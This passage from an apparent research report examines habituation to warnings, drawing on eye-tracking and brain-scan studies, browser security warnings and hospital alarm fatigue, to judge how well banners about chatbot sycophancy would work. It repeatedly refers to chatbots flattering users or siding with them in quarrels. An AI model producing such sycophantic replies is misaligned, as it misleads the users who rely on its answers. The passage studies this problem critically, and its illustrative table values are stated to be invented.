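Over the week, the average number of fixations on a warning fell 19%, from 9.1 to 7.35. More than half of that drop came between the first and second days. In the brain scans, activity in the visual areas declined from one showing to the next within a session. Across days, the clearest decline was in the insula, a region that other research links to anticipating unpleasant events.

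Attention partly recovered between sessions. The first showing of a warning each day drew about 0.37 more fixations than the last showing on the previous day. In a statistical model of the data, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition within a day, or 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. By that estimate, the break between sessions restored roughly half of that loss. The brain scans showed significant recovery on days two to four but not on day five. They showed no clear downward trend in recovery over the week, and with 15 people the day-five result could be chance, though it might also mean that recovery was weakening.

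Participants also got used to the polymorphic warnings, but more slowly. Going by the coefficients that Vance and colleagues report, fixations on these warnings fell about a third more slowly than fixations on static warnings within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week. They recovered no better overnight than fixations on static warnings did. The advantage was less certain when the researchers analysed how long people looked instead of how many fixations they made. In the appendix, they call that difference significant within a session, but the p-value they print is above 0.05, the usual cutoff. Participants also saw each version of a warning only once a day, five times in all, so the advantage might shrink once people knew all four versions well.

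In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) followed the decline over more showings within one session. They showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software, six times each. Activity in visual and frontal areas kept falling through all six showings, with no sign of levelling off. Meanwhile, activity rose in parts of the default mode network, a set of brain areas that become more active when the mind wanders.

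Kirwan and colleagues also found that warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary software in several brain areas, including the right anterior insula, which is associated with fear and arousal. But in these areas, the response to warnings weakened with repetition about as much as the response to software did. Alarming wording, such as the harm banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, might therefore produce a stronger response at first without preventing habituation.

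All these scanner samples are small, and the participants whose ages are known were in their twenties or just under. Participants lay still in a noisy machine and looked at pictures of warnings, rather than seeing warnings while trying to get something done. In the five-day experiment, they saw 160 warnings a day. (The 2017 paper gives the number as 260 in its discussion of limitations, but that figure includes the software pictures.) Seeing so many warnings in half an hour may cause faster habituation than seeing the same number over months.

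Responses to repeated warnings could also decline more among chatbot users than they did in the scanner. Participants had to rate every picture, and nothing else on the screen competed for their attention. On the fifth day, they still looked at each warning for about 2.1 of the 3 seconds available. Chatbot users have a reply to read, usually about themselves or their work, and no reason to study the banner above it.

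People may still heed a warning when their brains respond to it less. Vance and colleagues point out that people may look less because they recognize the warning and have already decided to do the safe thing. Most experienced drivers, for example, stop at stop signs without studying them. In the group's three-week field experiment on phones, however, adherence also declined, so the fall in attention may have practical consequences.

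Recognition alone is less likely to be enough for a sycophancy banner than for a stop sign. Drivers need to do the same thing at every stop sign, but users who see the banner need to reconsider whatever the chatbot has just told them, which is different each time and takes thought.

### Habituation that spreads from other notices

Habituation can generalize from one notification to others that look similar, so users could be partly habituated to a sycophancy warning before they have ever seen one. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day, including emails, app notices and system messages. If a chatbot shows its sycophancy warning in the same kind of box as an announcement about a new feature, users may give the warning as little attention as the announcement.

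The scanner experiments did not test whether habituation to harmless notices, such as email alerts, carries over to security warnings, but Kirwan and colleagues suggest testing it. Their results are mildly reassuring. The participants used computers regularly and had probably seen similar warnings before, yet their brains still responded strongly enough to the first showing for a clear decline to follow. This means any earlier habituation was incomplete.

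Behavioral studies summarized by Vance and colleagues are less encouraging. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. People had evidently stopped reading that type of box, not just the original message.

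In another experiment by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. This fits generalization, but some participants may have been making excuses, and people's explanations of their own inattention are weak evidence about an unconscious process.

For chatbots, the most obvious source of generalization is the small-print notice about mistakes. If a company added a sentence about sycophancy to that notice in the same type, it would be relying on people to reread something they had already learned to skip.

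However, *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed. A user who has stopped noticing a banner on a laptop might notice it again on a phone, at least for a while.

### A simple curve for the decline

The usual pattern, a steep fall followed by a slower one, can be written as a formula:

R(n) = R∞ + (R0 − R∞)e^(−kn)

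R(n) is the response after n earlier showings, R0 is the response to the first showing, and R∞ is the level at which the response settles. The constant k sets how fast the response declines. The response could be brain activity, fixations or, as in the table, the share of users who notice a warning. The numbers are invented for illustration because nobody has measured these values for a sycophancy warning.

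| Earlier showings | Warning A: fast decline to a floor of 20% (k = 0.1) | Warning B: slow decline to a floor of 20% (k = 0.02) | Warning C: fast decline to a floor of 50% (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 7 | 50% | 72% | 65% |
| 30 | 23% | 53% | 51% |
| 180 | 20% | 22% | 50% |

If each warning appears once a day, warning B would look better than warning C in a one-week trial, with 72% of users noticing B and 65% noticing C. After six months, 50% would still notice C but only 22% would notice B. Over long periods, the level at which noticing stops falling matters much more than how fast it falls, and a short experiment provides little information about that level. Even the five-day experiment showed each warning only 20 times.

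The measurements don't agree on the shape of the curve either. Anderson and colleagues found a sharp drop at the second showing, while Kirwan and colleagues found a roughly straight decline over six showings. The two results may be compatible, because a slow exponential decline looks almost straight at first, but k would have to differ a great deal between the experiments.

The formula also leaves out recovery. Fuller models, such as those in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems* (2024), include a memory that the stimulus builds up, and the response returns when the stimulus stops. As a crude version of recovery for warning A, we can suppose that each night restores a tenth of the gap between the current level and the original 80%. With one showing a day, noticing would settle at about 52% instead of sinking to 20%, because at that level the overnight gain equals the daily loss. With twenty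 showings a day, it would settle at about 27% for the first showing of the day and fall to 21% by the last.

These figures are optimistic if recovery weakens with repetition, which Thompson and Spencer's list implies might happen once the response has reached its lowest level. But they show why how many times a day a warning appears could matter as much as how many months it has been in use.

### When a banner never leaves the screen

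The formula counts separate showings, which a permanent banner doesn't have. An exposure could mean each time the user opens the chatbot, sends a message or looks at the banner.

Someone who opens a chatbot twice a day and sends 20 messages a day would have 360 exposures in six months if each opening counts as one, but 3,600 if each message does. If noticing followed warning A's curve, without recovery, it would fall to 23% after about two weeks when counting openings, but on the second day when counting messages.

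Counting each glance at the banner as one exposure is closest to what eye trackers measure. Habituation would then partly limit itself, because users who looked at the banner less would accumulate exposures more slowly. But people can take in a familiar shape at the edge of their vision, so counting glances might miss much of the exposure.

A permanent banner also gives users' response to the warning less time to recover. Participants in the five-day experiment went about 24 hours between sessions without seeing its warnings, but chatbot users would get a break from the banner only when they closed the chat. The heaviest users would therefore get the shortest breaks, and they presumably also have the most opportunity for looping.

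The same uncertainty affects the only direct measurement of a sycophancy banner's initial effect. If each of the eight turns in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment counts as an exposure, users may already have partly habituated to the banner by the time the researchers measured its effect. In that case, a warning shown once, just before the user made a decision, might have worked better.

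## What years of browser warnings show

Web browsers have warned people about unsafe sites for decades, and their makers can count how millions of users respond while shopping, banking or working. This is the longest natural test of warnings in everyday software. Unobtrusive symbols in the address bar have hardly changed what people do, but warnings that cover the whole page stop many of them.

### The padlock and the company name

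For years, a padlock in the address bar meant that the connection to a site was encrypted, so outsiders could not read or alter what the user sent. Some sites also paid for a certificate that required a check of the owner's legal identity, and browsers displayed the owner's name, such as "PayPal, Inc.", beside the address. A customer who landed on a fake PayPal page was supposed to notice that the name was missing.

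Small laboratory studies soon cast doubt on this. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes one in which an eye tracker showed that none of 16 people looked at the padlock while browsing normally. In another, the company name did not help 27 people tell real sites from fake ones. In a third, about half of the 28 participants noticed a new, more prominent display of the company name, but only a few seemed to use it when deciding whether to trust a site.

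Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested the company name on a far larger scale. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid it from 1% of people using Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of installations in each group. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have hesitated to type in passwords or card numbers. But both groups submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page visits, and they were about equally likely to let Chrome fill in their card details, download files or close the page.

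Users opened the information panel behind the name on 0.25% of page visits, compared with 0.02% when the name was hidden, but they did little else with the panel. At one of the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, people who couldn't see the name also made fewer visits, about 14 each instead of 19, though these figures aren't adjusted for how much people browsed overall.

All the sites in this analysis were genuine, so overlooking the missing name did users no harm. Some users might have become suspicious if the address had also looked wrong. The experiment also can't distinguish users who had stopped noticing the name from those who had never noticed it or never knew what it meant.

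Surveys by Thompson and colleagues suggest that many people had never paid attention to the company name and country shown in the browser's address bar. The researchers showed British and American participants the login page of a well-known financial company, sometimes with the wrong country beside the company name. No more than 8% of any group mentioned the country. One participant who did wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page with a tinyurl.com address. Six of the seven versions used a new layout meant to draw attention to the real address. Still, 85% of participants identified the site as Google, and no layout made them significantly less comfortable about logging in. Participants can't have grown used to these new layouts, but years of ignoring the address bar may have carried over.

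Many participants in these surveys did mention the padlock, or another sign of encryption, as a reason to feel safe. But a padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent site can have an encrypted connection too. In 2019, the FBI advised the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol in September 2023 because, according to Google, encryption had become standard and people mistook the padlock for a sign that the site itself was trustworthy.

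In slides for a talk about their research, Thompson and colleagues compared two dashboard lights, one reading "check engine" and the other "engine OK". A driver needs the first but would soon have no reason to look at the second. The browser padlock had become an "engine OK" light, and many users thought it meant the whole site was safe, not just the connection.

### Warnings that cover the page

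Blocking warnings have done much better. Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. Some warned of malware (harmful software) and others of phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving away passwords or other information. Connection warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm that it was securely connected to the real site.

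| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through | Average warnings per affected Chrome installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | 1.9 |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | 2.8 |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% | 3.7 |

The percentages are shares of warnings, not of people. The last column shows the average number of warnings per Chrome installation over roughly five weeks, counting only installations that displayed at least one. The Firefox figure for connection warnings comes from people testing an early version of the browser.

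For five of the six combinations of browser and warning, users turned back at least two-thirds of the time. These results surprised researchers, because laboratory participants had ignored most connection warnings. In two experiments, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a slightly older Firefox warning. But 46% of participants in one experiment later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Changes to the warning's wording may explain part of the difference, but the laboratory probably made people look more careless than they were.

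The older studies also include a rare direct comparison of quiet and blocking warnings. Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people simulated phishing emails. Among those who clicked the link, 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's quiet warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw its blocking warning and none of those who saw Firefox's blocking warning. The groups were small, but people were far more likely to be protected when the warning interrupted them.

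Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue. The most common connection error, a certificate from an unrecognized issuer, made up 56% of Chrome's connection warnings. Users clicked through this warning 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings. Users clicked through those 57% of the time, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Habituation would produce this pattern, but users could also be more surprised by an expired certificate, since it usually appears on a site that worked the day before, while a site with an unrecognized issuer triggers the warning on every visit.

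In the table, Chrome users more often ignored the types of warning that had appeared more times per affected installation. But nearly all the phishing and malware warnings were correct, while many connection warnings came from harmless sites that were badly configured. Users may therefore have been reacting to false alarms rather than repetition.

Adding obstacles made less difference than designers had expected. Chrome users bypassed phishing and malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Explanations helped few people because few people opened them. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings, so few people would probably open a link about sycophancy under a chatbot's banner.

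### Heeding a warning without understanding it

Google redesigned Chrome's connection warnings because users often clicked through them. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that separated the effect of the new wording from the effect of the new layout. With the old text and layout, users heeded 31% of warnings. Simpler text in the old layout raised this only to 32%. Adding the new layout raised it to 58%. That layout had a bright blue button for the safe choice and hid the option to proceed behind "Advanced". A yellow background did slightly worse than grey, though the designers had expected it to do better.

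When the grey version reached all users in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% in a count that ended in early January, which suggests the improvement was more than a brief response to novelty.

People still didn't understand the warning. In a survey, 49% of respondents who saw the new text correctly answered that a hacker might read their messages if they ignored the warning while checking email, compared with 38% of those who saw Chrome's old text. The question had only two possible answers, so respondents who saw the new text did no better than if they had guessed. The new text also didn't help respondents work out which of their data were at risk.

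This success would be hard to copy in a chatbot. Pressing the blue button keeps a browser user safe from the site even if they don't know why, but pressing "OK" under a sycophancy warning leaves the flattering answer on screen. The closest equivalent would be a prominent button that makes the chatbot argue the other side, though the user would still have to read the reply and take it seriously.

### How soon to repeat a warning

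*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) is the browser study that bears most directly on repetition. After someone overrides a connection warning, the browser waits before warning them again about the same problem on the same site. Chrome used to wait until it was restarted, which on average happened after slightly less than a day. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to that rule or to a wait of one day, three days, a week, a month or three months. They ran the experiment for three months so that the longest waits could expire, and then counted 1.6 million warnings over 28 days.

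Adherence rose with every increase in the waiting time, from 56% under the old rule to 75% with three months. That gain is nearly as large as the one from Chrome's redesign, but much of it could come from counting fewer repeat overrides, rather than from users paying more attention because they saw fewer warnings. Suppose that users heed 100 warnings a month, and five other people visit a harmless but badly configured office page on 20 working days, overriding every warning they see. If Chrome warns those five every day, they add 100 overrides, so adherence is 50%. If it warns them once a week and nobody becomes more attentive, they add only 20 overrides and adherence is 83%.

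Weinberger and Felt partly avoided this problem with a second measure: how often users who had overridden a warning heeded it when they saw it again. The rate was 16% under the old rule and about 26% after a wait of one or three months. The increase could be spontaneous recovery over a longer break. But it could also arise because people who visit the same faulty site every day, and presumably override the warning every time, account for a smaller share of the repeated warnings when the wait is long.

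Google chose one week because it treated a change of mind as a sign that the first decision might have been a mistake, and it did not want to preserve mistakes for months. Users heeded 72% of the 9.3 million warnings in a later count under the new rule.

### Why people click through

People who ignore a browser warning may have a reason. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018), over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users explained why they had or had not heeded a real warning just after responding to it. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. Reeder and colleagues found no dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that designers would have to correct a range of smaller misunderstandings.

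This counts against the idea that most users click through on autopilot. It is weaker evidence about habituation itself, which people can't reliably report.

Familiarity with a site seems to be one factor in whether users heed a warning about it. Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but on some days they ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they knew. This is discouraging for sycophancy warnings, which always concern a product the user has chosen and may have relied on for months.

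### Counting warnings instead of people

Browser data are good evidence against the claim that repetition always makes a warning stop working, but much weaker evidence about how one person's response changes over time. Akhawe and Felt could not track individual Firefox users, and most Chrome users saw too few warnings for their records to be informative. Adherence can therefore stay level across millions of people while it falls among those who see the most warnings.

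Chrome users also saw few warnings. According to Felt and colleagues, most saw no more than one connection warning a month, so a typical user would have seen about five at most between the redesign and the final count. A chatbot user could see a static banner more than five times on the first morning. Vance and colleagues did find a decline in adherence in a three-week phone experiment that followed the same people through repeated warnings.

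Leaving the warning page also doesn't always mean that a person stayed safe. Some users open the same site in another browser, which the first browser's data would record as a success. In a survey described in Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), about 10% to 11% of people who saw a Chrome warning said they would try this, compared with 5% to 8.5% of those who saw a redesigned Firefox warning. A chatbot user who dislikes a sycophancy warning could similarly take the question to another chatbot.

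### Consent banners, disclaimers and permission requests

Some notices, such as cookie consent banners, interrupt people much more often than security warnings do and have a worse record. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on security and privacy notices, including consent pop-ups, and concludes that users dismiss them more often than is desirable. Researchers blame both habituation and misunderstanding. Many consent banners are also designed to steer visitors towards accepting.

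Privacy policies have a similar problem. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) cites a large survey in which 74% of respondents skipped the privacy policy and 97% agreed to it. This suggests that requiring a click isn't enough to make people read. But privacy notices are an imperfect guide to sycophancy warnings, because a consent banner requests permission and doesn't warn that anything has gone wrong.

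Permission requests are slightly closer to sycophancy warnings, since each request concerns a particular action. Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too* examined 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome, along with survey answers from 25,706 users. When websites asked to know a user's location or to send notifications, users most often ignored or dismissed the request. That protects their privacy because the site doesn't get the permission, whereas ignoring a sycophancy warning leaves the user with the flattering answer.

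AI coding tools also ask for permission, for example before running a command or changing a file. A high approval rate alone would not prove that users had stopped reading the requests, because most requests may be harmless. A researcher would have to know how often users approved the harmful ones. Similarly, if a company reported only how often users clicked "continue" on a sycophancy warning, that rate would not show whether they had stopped reading it.

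The closest match to a static sycophancy banner is the small-print notice that AI can make mistakes. But AI companies do not seem to have published data on how many people still read it after months of use, or whether people who read it check more answers.

### Which case a sycophancy meter resembles

A small coloured meter beside a chat would be more like the padlock than a blocking warning, because users could keep chatting without noticing it. Users who did notice it would have to know what it measured and decide how to respond. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browser designers use active warnings about suspected problems instead of relying on people to notice subtle signs of safety.

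The meter would have one advantage over the company name. Google's experiment tested whether people noticed that something reassuring was missing, which is harder than noticing that a warning has appeared. A meter that turns amber might catch people's attention, at least at first.

The rest of the time, however, the meter would be green. Users might take that to mean the advice was good, much as they misread the padlock, when it would mean only that the detector had found no flattery. A meter that stayed grey until it detected flattery would avoid some of that false reassurance.

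A blocking warning would be harder to miss, but the high adherence rates in browsers come from warnings that most people see rarely and can obey with one click. If a chatbot interrupted its users several times a day, they might dismiss the warnings without reading them, as people do with cookie banners.

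## What hospital alarms show about months of exposure

Nurses and doctors get thousands of warnings a year, and hospital computers record who responded and when, so researchers can follow the same people for months. Most browser users see too few warnings to show how months of heavy exposure affect a person.

Clinical warnings come in two main kinds. Bedside monitors track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or the heart rhythm looks abnormal. Alerts in electronic health records appear on the clinician's screen, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly or opens the file of a patient who is due for a vaccine. Some are pop-ups that the clinician must close before continuing, while others appear at the side of the screen.

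Hospitals call the resulting problem alarm fatigue: slower or missing responses among people exposed to many alarms, most of which need no action.

### Alarms at the bedside

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, about 187 a day for each occupied bed.

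Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded traces and judged 88.8% to be false. Patient movement caused some of the false alarms. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a trace that resembles a deadly rhythm. A single patient with a faint heart signal produced 45% of the audited alarms, which makes the overall rate less representative. Even without that patient, at least about 80% of the alarms were false.

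Many correct alarms were nuisance alarms, which require no action. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, generally needs treatment only if it lasts 30 seconds or more. Drew and colleagues counted 168 correct alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. The rhythm lasted that long in 12 of the 168, and all 12 were life-threatening. Including false alarms, roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 signalled such an emergency, so nurses could not safely ignore these alarms even though they were so unreliable.

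Drew and colleagues recount a death at another hospital, where a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew and colleagues didn't measure how staff responded to alarms in their own study.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on a general ward required action. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted how many alarms requiring no action the same patient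 had set off in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These estimates come from a statistical model, and the pattern in the raw ward data is less clear. After 80 or more such alarms, nurses responded to half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than the 9.8 minutes at the lowest level of exposure. But a quarter of responses took longer than about 58 minutes, compared with 18 minutes at the lowest level. It seems more likely that nurses often came promptly but were sometimes busy elsewhere or had decided that the alarm could wait than that their reactions had dulled, which might have slowed all their responses. However,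 this interpretation rests on only 58 alarms.

The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. It also related response times to events in the previous two hours, so it can't show what happens over months.

### Following clinicians for months

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. Their record system alerted them when a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial. They responded to about half of the alerts at first, according to *Study*, a Health Data Management news report on the research. Their response rate fell by 2.7% of its previous value every two weeks before levelling off, and was still 35% in the final week.

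But over the same period, the share of alerts that led a physician to refer a patient to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%. Physicians may have run out of suitable patients or learned which ones would refuse, so loss of attention may not explain the whole drop. Still, the response rate fell by less than a third, while referrals fell by nearly three-quarters. A company that counted only clicks on a sycophancy warning could likewise miss most of the decline in how often users acted on it.

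At Duke University's hospitals and clinics, clinicians also came to spend less time on a new pop-up about uncontrolled blood pressure, which required them to choose or type a response before continuing. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) reports that the typical clinician kept it open for 10 seconds during its first two months. This fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there for the rest of the study. Clinicians who already know the wording can answer faster without ignoring the pop-up, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it changed anyone's treatment. Still, an experiment that ended after two months would have found no decline.

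The longest record comes from Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), who in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* analysed 41 months of data from 418 physicians at UCLA's clinics. When a patient's answers to a questionnaire suggested depression, an alert appeared in the physician's window without interrupting. The physician could use it to add a diagnosis, open guidance or record what follow-up was under way. Like an ambient indicator, the alert could be left alone, but it appeared only after a worrying result.

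From September 2017 to January 2019, physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts each month, with little change. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts during the same visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown, so neither can have started it.

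The number of alerts a physician had seen in the previous 90 days, of any kind except those about medication, mattered more than how many others appeared during the same visit. After adjusting for differences between physicians and patients, Murad and colleagues estimated these response rates:

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Share of depression alerts that got a response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
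| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The result was similar when the researchers compared each physician's own responses at different times. The pattern therefore did not arise only because heavily alerted physicians were less responsive to begin with. But a physician usually sees more alerts in a quarter with more patients, so the extra work could explain part of it.

Half of the physicians saw the depression alert 72 times or fewer over the whole period, or less than twice a month. The steady first phase is good evidence that a quiet warning can keep getting responses for more than a year if it is rare and concerns something specific. It is much weaker evidence about a warning that someone sees every day. A response could be a single click to record that the patient was already in treatment, so the figures don't show how often the alert improved care.

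### Three causes under one name

Researchers rarely say how to measure alarm fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of it. That review used the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported whether clinicians were right to dismiss alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

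Even that measure wouldn't show why nurses fail to respond. A nurse may have habituated to the alarm and barely notice it. She may hear it but be busy with another patient. Or she may hear it, have time to go, and decide from experience that it is probably nothing. A break may help a nurse who has habituated, and an overworked nurse needs a lighter workload, but neither would give a nurse a reason to respond if she has correctly learned that an alarm is nearly always useless.

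*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centers in and around New York. The overload explanation is that clinicians have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The desensitization explanation, which is close to habituation, is that an alert loses its effect because people keep seeing it.

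The study found that clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Their number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient within a year. The 10% figure applies to that increase in share, not to each time a reminder reappears.

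Repeated reminders could cause habituation, but Ancker and colleagues treated repetition as a sign that a reminder gave the clinician little information. Clinicians dismissed 88% of the repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder about a patient, and 52% when they had accepted it. The difference might reflect a settled decision about each patient, or some clinicians might dismiss nearly every reminder.

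To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers conclude that their data do not support desensitization, but the test was weak because the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year in the same system. If habituation carries over to new reminders, the clinicians may have half-ignored these from the first day, leaving little decline to observe. Embi and Leonard did find a decline, though they couldn't isolate its cause.

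The evidence that clinicians use judgment is more direct. For a second, larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the researchers classed only 50 of 11,745 alarms as critical. Nurses responded to those in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms went 10.4 minutes or more without a response. "Their intuition was correct," Bonafide said of the nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. But two nursing researchers, in a commentary on the study, called the delays "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

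Both views can be right. Fifty alarms are too few to show that nurses' intuition is safe, and the most serious alarms may also sound different. MDedge's *Measuring Response Time to Monitor Alarms* reports that nurses responded more slowly towards the end of the working day, which suggests tiredness, and that response times also varied with the number of patients assigned to each nurse. But nurses responded much faster to critical alarms, which they could not have done if they no longer noticed alarms.

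*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference across 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm alarms the monitor rated severe and 132 seconds to confirm those it rated minor. A higher alarm load added little delay. Responses to severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and responses to minor ones slowed by one second for about every five. These delays were the effect of a busy hour rather than of months in the job.

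The physicians in Murad and colleagues' study also distinguished between alerts. The odds that they would respond to the depression alert rose by about 5% with each point on the patient's questionnaire, so the odds for a patient scoring 20 would be about twice those for a patient scoring 5. The score appeared at the top of the alert, so physicians may have been reading it, but they could also have noticed how unwell the patient was.

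Other evidence suggests that clinicians often don't consider each alert individually. Baysari and colleagues argue in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) that overloaded clinicians come to dismiss alerts out of habit rather than judgment. In the survey in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Skipping a whole class of alerts can still be sensible if they rarely matter. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts probably had little effect.

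Habituation has the least direct support of the three causes, mainly because it is hard to isolate in hospital data. If it simply built up with time on the ward, nurses who worked more days should report more alarm fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports no significant difference between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But the study included only 70 nurses, who rated their own fatigue, and those most bothered by alarms may have cut their hours. Hospitals could run a better test by checking their existing records to see whether clinicians respond to more alerts just after returning from a holiday.

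### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Most hospital alarms resemble triggered warnings because they go off when something happens to a patient. None of the long studies examined a warning that stayed on screen unchanged, so they provide little evidence about the static banner that the attorneys general requested. They are more relevant to the other request, for notices to users who have received sycophantic outputs.

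Chatbot users have some advantages over clinicians, since they are rarely responsible for several patients at once and a well-designed sycophancy warning could be fairly uncommon. If someone gets 20 replies a day and a detector flags one in ten, they would see 180 warnings in 90 days, which is in the range where the physicians in Murad and colleagues' study responded most often. If every reply carried a warning, they would see 1,800, far more than the number at which the physicians' response rate had halved. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the same limits may not apply to chatbot users.

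A company could also make a good warning less effective by adding other warnings, such as the reminders that new laws require. The additional alerts at UCLA seem to have weakened the depression alert in this way.

In other respects, clinicians are probably a best case for continued attention to warnings. They are trained to respond, a patient may die if they don't, and their employer can check which warnings they ignored. The 35% response rate after 36 weeks in Embi and Leonard's study came from professionals at work. A chatbot user has no comparable duty, and usually nobody else is there to notice the warning or ask about it.

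Clinicians also get feedback that chatbot users lack. A nurse who checks on a child can usually see at once whether the alarm was right, so after months she has good reason to trust some alarms more than others. Someone whose chatbot has just taken their side in a quarrel has no such check. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies as better than critical ones, so users may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm. After dismissing a hundred correct warnings, a user might become confident that the detector is broken.

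A bedside alarm is about a patient, and checking it doesn't require the nurse to admit a mistake. Drug alerts are a closer match for sycophancy warnings because they challenge a decision the clinician has just made. In Ancker and colleagues' data, the median clinician accepted 19% of reminders, which mostly suggested additional care, but the median acceptance rate for drug alerts rounded to zero. Many drug alerts are irrelevant, which may account for much of the gap. Still, it would be risky to assume that people will heed a warning that they may be wrong as often as physicians heed a vaccine reminder, especially when the warning interrupts praise they are enjoying.

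## How often a warning can be wrong before users ignore it

Hospital monitors give many false alarms partly because real emergencies are rare, and a sycophancy detector could have the same problem. Users can learn to trust or ignore ambient indicators and triggered warnings depending on how often they seem right about particular replies. A static banner avoids false alarms because it isn't about any particular reply.

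### Why rare sycophancy makes most warnings wrong

Three numbers determine how many of a detector's warnings are correct. Sensitivity (s) is the share of sycophantic replies that it flags. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. The base rate (b) is the share of all replies that are sycophantic. Correct warnings then make up s × b of all replies, and false warnings make up f × (1 − b). The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of warnings that are correct, follows from these:

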